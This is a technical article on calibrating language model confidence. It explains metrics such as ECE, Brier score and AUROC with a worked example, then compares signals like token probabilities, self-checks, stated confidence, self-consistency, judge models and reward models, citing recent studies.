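# Calibrating language model confidence from several kinds of evidence

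## What calibration means for a language model's answer

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events happen. The idea is old in meteorology. A weather service is well calibrated at 70 percent if it rains on seven of every ten days for which it gave a 70 percent chance of rain. The same test applies to a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, if each of its answers comes with a confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1 stated as the probability that the answer is correct. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

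Developers rarely report whether their models are calibrated. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figure. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. Anyone who wants to act on a model's confidence therefore usually has to measure its calibration themselves, and often has to correct the confidence too.

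Post-hoc calibration corrects a model's confidence without changing the model. The model first answers a set of questions. A grader gives each answer a correctness label, 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and we record one or more signals, which are measurable quantities that carry information about whether the answer is correct. We use these labelled answers, called the calibration set, to fit a small map from the signals to a probability of correctness. We then apply the same map to new answers and use a separate test set to check whether the probabilities match how often answers are correct.

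An invented example with 100 answers is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. The only signal is a raw confidence, which takes three values:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

The model is overconfident in every group and is right 68 times in all. The event to predict is "this answer is right", which has two outcomes even when the question had five options or infinitely many. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) distinguishes this top-label calibration from the stricter requirement that the probabilities of all the options be accurate together.

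### What counts as correct

The labels that mark a model's answers as right or wrong can themselves be wrong, even in the easy case of a question with one short right answer. A rule-based checker compares the model's answer with a stored reference, and its typical mistake is to reject a right answer in an unexpected form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example from a set of 500 maths problems, where the checker rejected the answer 0.028672 because the reference gave the same number as the fraction 448/15625. Over the 500 problems, the checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such graders, reports the same tendency more widely. On mathematics, at least 99 percent of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept only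 86 to 93 percent of the right answers on average, and only 35 to 58 percent on general-science questions. Results also depend heavily on configuration. Two settings of one checking library disagreed on 49.9 percent of a set of rewrites that were all equivalent to the reference.

A second language model can do the grading instead. On the same 500 maths problems, it made more errors of both kinds, with 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances. Model grading looks far more accurate on short factual questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B-Instruct grade answers to trivia-style questions. They screened 200 of the graded answers by string matching, then read by hand the 34 that looked suspicious and 10 that did not. They found one actual grading error, a mix-up of two South African football stadiums. Their figure of 99.5 percent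 accuracy assumes that the answers they did not read were graded correctly, but the gap from the maths result is still large, which suggests checking a judge by hand on the task it will be used for. They also count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, where another convention would put it in a separate class, and no audit can settle which to use.

For code, the usual label is whether the program passes a set of tests. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, preferred this to an exact match with a known solution, which is too strict because different programs can do the same job. But incorrect code can also pass tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes passing the developer-written tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, as necessary but not sufficient for a correct fix. Using additional tests, *UTBoost* (2025) found that 92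 of the 584 fixes (15.7 percent) that had passed on 26 weakly tested tasks in the benchmark's Verified edition were wrong. This rate does not apply to the benchmark as a whole. Some errors are hard to detect from the tests alone. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 36.4 percent of the certainly incorrect fixes it examined were wrong because they introduced an extra change in behaviour. Spiess and colleagues point out that tests can also be mistaken or unstable, which makes them fail correct code.

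If the checker's errors lean in one direction, the map's confidence will too. Suppose the checker in the 100-answer example marks one in ten right answers as wrong, evenly across the groups. The top group then has 36 answers labeled right out of 50, and a map fitted on those labels returns 0.72 when the true share is 0.80. The map would still appear perfectly calibrated on a test set labeled by the same checker, because calibration is always measured against labels.

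Long text has no settled label for correctness, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still treat it as an open problem. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) replaces right-or-wrong labels with a scale, for instance from 0 to 5, and rescales the result. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) instead breaks a response into self-contained claims, each with its own label and confidence. According to the same paper, calibration over whole responses is not the sum of the calibrations over claims. What a confidence of 0.9 means therefore depends on how the text is labeled. A biography with nine true statements and one false one is wrong under a strict label, scores 0.9 under a graded one, and becomes ten separate cases when split into claims.

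The rule used to label answers as correct can change which confidence signal looks best. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, scored eight confidence methods on four models and four datasets under seven correctness rules, and the ranking of the methods changed with the rule. Answer length explains a good part of this. The probability a model gives to a whole answer is a product of numbers below 1, so it falls as the answer grows. Some popular word-overlap rules also give long answers low marks, so the signal and the label agree for a reason unrelated to truth. Under such rules, answer length alone performed well as a confidence signal, but it came last when a language model did the grading. A similar shared bias is a concern when one model both supplies the signal and judges the answer. Random errors in the label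 are less serious because they pull every signal's measured ranking power toward chance without favouring any of them. The label should be chosen before anyone sees the signals, because choosing it afterwards can unintentionally determine which signal ranks highest.

### Measuring calibration

Write $p$ for the confidence and $y$ for the label. Perfect calibration means

$$P(y=1 \mid p) = p \quad \text{for every value of } p \text{ that occurs.}$$

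Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, and as Lane observes, its confidence can match that outcome exactly only at 0 or 1. If a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.7 and seven are right, that set is perfectly calibrated.

The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between the share right and the mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

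$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$. With one bin per group, the example gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13. (A real estimate from 100 answers would also carry a good deal of sampling error.)

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, and lower is better:

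$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score in the example is 0.2205. The ten wrong answers given at 0.95 confidence each have a squared error of 0.9025, and together they account for about two fifths of the total.

If every answer instead gets a confidence of 0.68, the overall share of right answers, then all the answers fall in one bin whose mean confidence equals its share right, and ECE is exactly 0. The Brier score is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176, slightly better than the original 0.2205. This constant forecast does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, yet it is perfectly calibrated and beats the model's own confidence on both measures. Spiess and colleagues use it as the baseline for a skill score, the fraction by which a forecast improves on the constant's Brier score. The raw confidence in the example has a skill of about −0.01.

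What the constant forecast lacks shows up in AUROC, the probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac12 P(p^{+}=p^{-})$$

The example has 68 × 32 = 2,176 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The raw confidence ranks the right answer higher in 1,418 of them, counting each tie as half, for an AUROC of 0.65. The constant forecast ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't show whether a confidence of 0.95 should have been 0.80.

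### Separating calibration from refinement

The Brier score mixes the two qualities, and a little algebra separates them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Take a group with confidence $p$ of which a share $q$ is right. Its average squared error is

$$q(p-1)^2+(1-q)p^2 \;=\; p^2-2pq+q \;=\; (p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Averaging over groups $k$ with weights $w_k$ gives

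$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration part}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,q_k(1-q_k)}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

The calibration part is similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Refinement error is the error that remains when each group's confidence equals its true share of correct answers. It remains because the groups still contain both right and wrong answers, and no single confidence fits both. In the example, the calibration part is 0.0185 and the refinement error is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.202.

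The best repair is plain from the first table. Replace 0.95 by 0.80, 0.75 by 0.60 and 0.55 by 0.50.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.13 | 0.2205 | 0.0185 | 0.2020 | 0.65 |
| Constant 0.68 | 0 | 0.2176 | 0 | 0.2176 | 0.50 |
| Each group recalibrated | 0 | 0.2020 | 0 | 0.2020 | 0.65 |

The constant and the recalibrated forecast are equally good by ECE, but their Brier scores differ by 0.0156, which is the gain from knowing which group an answer belongs to. This raises the skill score to about 0.07. The gain is modest, but according to Spiess and colleagues, the German weather service takes 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes that weather forecasters have split the Brier score in this way for decades, while people in machine learning routinely report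 only the total.

Refinement error and AUROC both reflect how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. However, swapping the confidences of two groups of answers changes AUROC but not refinement error, because the groups themselves stay the same.

### Why a map cannot lower refinement error

Let $g$ be any map that replaces each confidence $p_k$ by a new number $g(p_k)$. The Brier score becomes

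$$\sum_k w_k\bigl(g(p_k)-q_k\bigr)^2+\sum_k w_k\,q_k(1-q_k).$$

The map $g$ appears only in the first sum. Setting $g(p_k)=q_k$ makes that sum zero, but no map can bring the total below the second sum, which is 0.202. The mapped score's refinement error cannot be lower than this either. Refinement error is the Brier score after an ideal recalibration, and recalibrating the output of $g$ amounts to applying a single map to the original confidence.

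A map can do harm, though, by merging groups. If it gives the 0.75 and 0.55 groups the same output, they become one group of 50 answers with 28 right, and refinement error rises to 0.2032. Merging all three groups gives the constant forecast, with a refinement error of 0.2176. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that refinement error is the lowest risk post-hoc calibration can reach, for every proper loss (one that rewards honest probabilities) and every measurable map. A strictly increasing map leaves refinement error unchanged. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of calibration methods, compares methods by the change in Brier score because a method can reduce ECE by blurring distinctions that the model had made correctly.

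Real measurements follow the pattern closely. Xi and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-14B to give a confidence with each of its answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. ECE was 0.178, the Brier score 0.184 and AUROC 0.825. They then adjusted the confidences with isotonic regression, which fits a function of any shape that never decreases. ECE fell to 0.013 and the Brier score to 0.128, while AUROC stayed at 0.825. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations just before the answer had about the same ECE, 0.015, but a Brier score of 0.081 and an AUROC of 0.948. The classifier is a much better guide to which answers to trust than the adjusted confidences, but ECE doesn't reflect this difference.

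The confidence score therefore sets the floor on the Brier score, and only new information can lower the Brier score further. Suppose a document search supports 40 of the 50 answers in the example's top group, and 36 of those 40 are right. Of the 10 answers it doesn't support, 4 are right. Giving the two parts separate confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 lowers the Brier score from 0.202 to 0.182, while ECE stays at 0.

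This information comes from several kinds of signals. Token probabilities are the numbers the model computes for each piece of its answer as it writes. Stated confidence is the figure or phrase the model produces when a prompt asks how sure it is. Internal activations can be the input to a small classifier trained to predict correctness, as in the experiment by Xi and colleagues. Self-consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one when the model answers the same question repeatedly. A verifier is a model or program that scores or checks a finished answer. Retrieval support measures how far retrieved documents entail or contradict the answer.

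## Evidence from the model itself

Five signals come from the answering model alone. They differ in how much compute they use and what access to the model they require. In the table, K is the number of times the model answers the same question.

| Signal | Raw scale | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 to 1 | None | Token probabilities |
| Probability of "True" in a self-check | 0 to 1 | One short query | Token probabilities |
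| Stated confidence | 0 to 1, mostly near the top | A few more words | Text |
| Self-consistency | Multiples of 1/K | K − 1 more answers | Text |
| Semantic entropy | 0 to ln K, lower is surer | K − 1 more answers and a grouping step | Text, or token probabilities for one version |

### Token probability

The probability of each token depends on the question and the tokens already written. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$ to a question $q$, the log-probability of the whole answer and its length-normalised version are

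$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln p(t_j\mid q,t_{<j}),\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}.$$

The exponential of $s_{\text{sum}}$ is the probability of the whole answer, and the exponential of $s_{\text{avg}}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The two can rank answers differently. A one-token answer with probability 0.80 has a higher whole-answer probability than an eight-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.95, because $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. The geometric mean, which normalises for length, ranks the eight-token answer higher, at 0.95 against 0.80.

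Both numbers measure how likely the model is to write these particular words, not how likely the answer is to be right. A fact with ten natural phrasings can therefore get a low whole-answer probability in each of them. If the model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer is conditional on that reasoning. It can be close to 1 because the answer follows from the earlier steps, even when one of those steps is wrong.

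On multiple-choice questions, the usual method scores every option and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Dividing each option's log-probability by its length in tokens before the softmax makes the probabilities more even. For example, if two five-token options have log-probabilities of −5 and −10, the softmax gives the better one a probability of 0.993 without length normalisation but 0.73 with it. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested both versions on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. The unnormalised version separated right from wrong answers better for all five models tested, with an AUROC of 0.753 against 0.555 for Qwen-7B, though the results are not perfectly comparable because the two versions sometimes choose different answers. On TruthfulQA,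 a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the unnormalised version did better for only three of the five models.

Confidence scores derived from token probabilities can be poorly calibrated and still rank answers well. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested fifteen confidence methods on short factual questions. On questions with a single right answer, LLaMA-3.1-70B was right 48 percent of the time, but its token-based confidence averaged 0.776. The AUROC was 0.809, level with the best of the other methods, so this score is a good starting point for post-hoc calibration.

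### Asking the model to check its answer

A second query can show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The signal is the probability of "True" as the next token, relative to the two permitted replies:

$$c=\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}$$

Phalod adds up the probabilities of common variants of each word, such as the upper-case form, because models split text into tokens differently. The query takes little compute because the model generates only one token.

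The study covers five open-weight models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Each model chose an answer by its length-normalised score and then judged that answer. The table gives the results on ARC-Challenge with the default checking prompt. Each cell lists the result for length-normalised probability first, then the result for the self-check.

| Model | Share right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
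|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.534 | 0.134 → 0.064 | 0.269 → 0.204 | 0.547 → 0.759 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.492 | 0.119 → 0.272 | 0.272 → 0.287 | 0.557 → 0.765 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.602 | 0.166 → 0.239 | 0.268 → 0.238 | 0.555 → 0.886 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.279 | 0.080 → 0.538 | 0.221 → 0.492 | 0.484 → 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.278 | 0.383 → 0.339 | 0.427 → 0.370 | 0.511 → 0.463 |

The self-check halved ECE for Phi-2 and raised it by almost half for Qwen-7B. Dropping it for Qwen-7B on that basis would be a mistake, because Qwen-7B had the largest gain in AUROC of any model, 0.33 (95 percent interval 0.29 to 0.37). Qwen-7B's raw self-check is hardly usable as a probability, since its Brier score of 0.238 is barely better than the 0.240 of a constant forecast of 0.602, but a calibration map can fix that. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ECE improved, but the self-check ranked the model's answers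 no better than chance.

On TruthfulQA the self-check was much less reliable. For Qwen-7B the gain in AUROC shrank to 0.07, and the unnormalised token probability, which needs no second query, did better (0.742 against 0.667). TinyLlama's self-check had an AUROC of 0.363, so it tended to score wrong answers above right ones. For Qwen-1.5B, changing the opening sentence of the checking prompt raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. A plausible reason, which Phalod offers only as an interpretation, is that a model can detect weak reasoning but miss a fluent false statement. If the model has learned a misconception, it will probably give the wrong answer and then rate it as correct. A separate verifier model may not have learned the same misconception.

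### Which models return token probabilities

Both signals need numbers that several providers no longer return. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log-probabilities. It also doesn't accept custom values for temperature or top_p, the settings that control how much repeated answers vary. The November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention log-probabilities.

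The restriction is older than GPT-6. A developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Another developer, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get them from those two models by turning reasoning off, but received an empty list when the request also imposed a fixed output format, which many people use for classification. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, so this workaround is unavailable.

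Google gave developers access to Gemini's log-probabilities and later withdrew it. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests for them had suddenly begun to fail on the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews. One of these developers also lost access on Gemini 2.5, but J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An unnamed respondent in that thread wrote that the change was intentional and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. That reply is weaker evidence than a documentation page, but it fits the developers' reports.

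A calibration map built on token probabilities can suddenly become unusable if the model is closed and its provider stops returning them. Open-weight models avoid this risk because whoever runs them has every token probability. Without token probabilities, the self-check can still be done by asking the model for "True" or "False" many times and counting the replies. Wang and colleagues found that this lowered AUROC on single-answer questions from 0.729 to 0.681 for LLaMA-3.1-70B.

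### Stated confidence

Stated confidence works with any model that returns text. A program converts the model's figure or phrase to a number between 0 and 1.

Stated confidence tends to be far too high. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-70B gave an average confidence of 0.948 on the single-answer questions but got 48 percent of them right, and the AUROC was only 0.584. Asking for the confidence in a separate query, after the answer, lowered the average to 0.636 and raised AUROC to 0.665. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence was a much better guide to correctness in the trivia experiment by Xi and colleagues. Because results vary so much between models and question sets, stated confidence needs to be tested on each model and question set where it is used.

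### Agreement among repeated answers

Self-consistency also needs only text, but a lot more of it. The model chooses its tokens with some randomness, so its K answers can differ. If the most common one appears $n_{\max}$ times, then

$$C=\frac{n_{\max}}{K}.$$

With three samples, C is 1 if all three agree, 2/3 if only two agree, and 1/3 if all differ. A map $g$ fitted on C therefore has at most three outputs, however flexible it is. On a yes-or-no question it has at most two, because at least two of the three answers must agree.

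A question can also move between these values by chance. Suppose a model gives one answer 80 percent of the time and a single other answer the rest of the time. Three samples all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so the same question scores 1 about half the time and 2/3 the other half. With 50 samples, the standard error of the share is still about 0.06, and sampling takes 50 times the compute of a single answer. The minimum possible C also depends on the number of options. With four options and 50 samples, even a model that guesses at random gets a C of at least 0.26.

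In free text, a program first has to decide which answers are the same. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

$$H=-\sum_{c}P(c)\ln P(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$. Another version weights the samples by their token probabilities. The five replies "Paris", "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France" and "Lyon" have an entropy of 1.33 when compared as strings. Grouping the four Paris replies together lowers it to 0.50, so a grouping error directly changes the signal.

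Entropy depends on the sizes of all the answer groups, while self-consistency depends only on the largest. Splits of 3–2 and 3–1–1 both have a C of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. With three samples, count-based entropy adds no information beyond C, because each of the three possible values of C corresponds to a single entropy value. Entropy is also a property of the question rather than of a particular answer, so "Paris" and "Lyon" in the example get the same value.

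Agreement among sampled answers often looks better than stated confidence in direct comparisons. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew five samples per question from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. On the benchmark MATH-500, the entropy of the answers had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.84, and stated confidence had one between 0.60 and 0.72. But they labeled a question reliable only if all five answers were right. If a question has one right answer, any disagreement guarantees the label "unreliable", which favors agreement in the comparison.

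### Why agreement can be confidently wrong

Repeated answers from one model are not independent evidence that an answer is correct. As K grows, C converges to the probability that the model gives its most likely answer. More samples measure this probability more precisely, but they add no information about whether that answer is correct. Chaudhury and colleagues give an example in which five solutions all reach the same wrong answer, 20. The entropy is zero, as it would be if all five were right.

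*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often this happens. In the study, 53 students in a graduate computer science course ran models from the GPT-4.1 family on two hard benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, which has competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Each student compared two conditions on the same questions: nano against mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. They drew 50 samples per question and condition, for a total of 265,000 samples over 394 distinct questions. The label was whether the majority answer was right.

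Agreement and correctness went together in every condition, but weakly. The rank correlation ran from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. The GPQA results show where it was weakest:

| Model | Mean C | Majority right | Rank correlation (95% interval) | ECE | Wrong when C ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.34) | 0.36 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 (0.24 to 0.46) | 0.30 | 36% |
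| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.20 (0.07 to 0.33) | 0.41 | 48% |

(The row for mini without step-by-step reasoning comes from the comparison with GPT-4.1.) The largest model's samples agreed with each other most, but it was no more accurate than mini. High agreement was only weak evidence that its answer was correct, since the majority answer was wrong 52 percent of the time overall and still 48 percent of the time when at least four in five samples agreed (interval 40 to 56 percent).

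The correlation for GPT-4.1 was 0.18 lower than for mini, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.31. Ding chose this comparison after seeing earlier analyses, so its p-value of 0.025 is descriptive. The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did, 0.89 against 0.82, at the same accuracy. The gaps in ECE and correlation were in the same direction but too uncertain to be strong evidence on their own.

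Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions twice and drew new samples. Mini's majority answer stayed the same in content across the orderings for only 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56 percent. Both models also chose option D about 15 or 16 percent of the time, whatever it contained, compared with the 25 percent expected if they used the letters equally. A simple precaution is to change the order of the options from sample to sample, so that a preference for a position shows up as disagreement instead of false confidence.

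Answers from different models are also less independent than they look. In a smaller check, Ding drew ten samples per question from three Claude models and compared their majority answers with GPT-4.1's on 46 GPQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 71 percent. The rate expected by chance, given which options each model tends to choose, was 38 percent. Among the questions that each of the other Claude models and GPT-4.1 both got wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12. The Opus result could be chance (p = 0.07). All four models were wrong on six questions, though at least one of these may have a wrong answer key. Shared training data or shared misconceptions could explain the matches.

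Ding also compared self-consistency with other signals for GPT-4.1 mini, using only 50 questions per benchmark. On GPQA, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency (interval 0.05 to 0.57), 0.21 for stated confidence averaged over ten replies (−0.10 to 0.49) and 0.19 for the probability of "True" (−0.10 to 0.45). The intervals overlap so much that another 50 questions could easily change the order. The program could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and 3 of the 50 AIME questions, so any system that relies on this signal needs a rule for missing values.

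Averaging the signals' ranks gave a correlation of 0.30, no better than self-consistency alone, but by far the lowest ECE, at 0.13. The low ECE is probably partly a coincidence, because averaged ranks centre on about 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, and mini answers about half of GPQA correctly. Larger experiments are needed to show whether stated confidence adds anything to self-consistency.

Agreement was more useful for saving money. In a simulation on the stored samples, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same majority error. Ding also simulated passing questions with low agreement to a larger model. This beat random routing but did worse than using mini for everything, because the larger model was no better on the hard questions.

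### When several answers are correct

Agreement also gives too low a confidence when a question has more than one right answer. Wang and colleagues describe a model asked 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug. Six replies are acetaminophen, twelve are ibuprofen and two are wrong. The model is right 90 percent of the time, yet acetaminophen gets a confidence of 0.3. If a model is right with probability $a$ and spreads its right answers evenly over $m$ options, agreement for each is about $a/m$, which is 0.15 when $a=0.9$ and $m=6$.

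To measure the effect, they built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions share templates, such as a request to name one winner of a given award between two years, and a wider range of years admits more answers. LLaMA-3.1-70B became more accurate as the number of right answers rose, while its average confidence fell on most measures:

| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
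|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 0.480 | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.617 |
| Self-consistency | 0.513 | 0.489 | 0.402 | 0.359 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 0.608 | 0.579 | 0.497 | 0.452 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.754 |
| Stated confidence | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.931 | 0.923 |

Self-consistency is close to the true accuracy in the first column and 26 points too low in the last. The self-check and stated confidence barely change across the columns because they are based on one answer, regardless of the alternatives, but both are too high throughout. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, self-consistency fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA and by 0.056 for the 8-billion one. The drop was greater for the larger model because it has learned more of the right answers, so its responses vary among more of them.

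A map fitted on one kind of question will be wrong on the other. Fitting on a mixture doesn't help, because C can be 0.5 when the model's answers are split between a right one and a wrong one or between two right ones, and the map has to return the same number in both cases. On the full mixture, the AUROC of self-consistency fell from 0.802 to 0.753.

Wang and colleagues propose adding up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers, so that several likely answers all raise the total. This scored 0.767 on the mixture, a modest gain over plain agreement, and 0.805 on single-answer questions. Adding up each answer's share of the samples instead doesn't work, because the shares always add to 1 and every question gets the same score. The method therefore can't be used with closed models that return only text.

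## Evidence from verifiers, tools and retrieved documents

A model that has learned a misconception can repeat it in every sample and then rate it as true. Evidence from outside the model can expose such errors, because a test program or an encyclopedia doesn't depend on what the model has learned. But few of these signals are probabilities that the answer is correct.

| Source | Output | What the output measures |
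|---|---|---|
| Judge model's verdict | Pass or fail | The judge's assessment of the answer |
| Judge model's confidence | 0 to 1 | How sure the judge is, usually too high |
| Reward model for whole answers | Any real number | Preference over other answers to the same prompt |
| Reward model for single steps | 0 to 1 | Chance of reaching a right answer from this step |
| Unit test or calculator | Pass or fail | One specific property of the answer |
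| Search engine | A score on its own scale | Similarity between a passage and the question |
| Entailment model | Probabilities | Whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim |

### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that reads a question and an answer and gives a verdict. A judge that labels the calibration set can compare each answer with a reference. A judge that supplies a signal has to work without one, because new questions come with no reference answer. (One judge should not do both jobs, since a signal must not also be the label.)

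*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two rates, estimated on answers that humans have also labelled. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a share $a$ of all answers is right, Bayes' rule turns a pass into a probability:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{a\,q_1}{a\,q_1+(1-a)(1-q_0)}$$

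Even if a judge's error rates never change, the probability that an answer is right given the judge's verdict depends on how many of the answers are right overall. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half the answers are right, an answer that passes has a 0.75 probability of being right, and one that fails has a 0.125 probability. If 80 percent are right, those probabilities rise to 0.92 and 0.36.

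Asking the judge to state its confidence gives a finer scale, but the number tends to be too high. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats overconfidence as a known fault of judges, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines it in 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured how large the error can be when a model judges a claim without documents. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.235 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 0.394 for GPT-4o-mini on HoVER, where checking a claim means linking several facts.

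They replaced stated confidence with two other signals combined. One is usually the gap between the probabilities of "True" and "False". The other measures whether the judge's explanations stay compatible when the judge is prompted to assume first that the claim is true and then that it is false. ECE fell to 0.129 and 0.208 in the same two tests. Part of this improvement may come from the change of scale alone. A judge that gives "True" a probability of 0.8 and "False" 0.2 has a gap of 0.6, so using the gap lowers an overconfident judge's scores without ranking its verdicts any better.

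### Reward models for whole answers

Developers train reward models to score answers, usually so that another model can learn from the scores. In the standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the training data consist of pairs of answers to one prompt, with a note of which answer people preferred. The model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $q$ a score $r(q,y)$, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference:

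$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(q,y_1)-r(q,y_2))}}$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the resulting probability. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score can't be read as a probability and needs a separate calibration step.

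The scores have no fixed zero point, and the constant added to them could also differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the training loss, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 might then be high for one question and low for another, but a single map fitted on raw scores would treat both alike. Comparing an answer's score with those of other sampled answers to the same question removes the constant, but it also removes any information about whether all of those answers are bad.

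Published calibration figures for reward models may not show how well the models' scores predict correctness. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), researchers commonly use expected calibration error to assess predicted preferences. A reward model can correctly predict that people will prefer one wrong answer to another, which counts as a success on this measure. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four candidate answers per prompt, by converting the four scores into probabilities of being the best. The best-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. However, these probabilities add up to 1 even if all four candidates are wrong, so they can't serve as probabilities of correctness without further fitting.

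### Reward models for single steps

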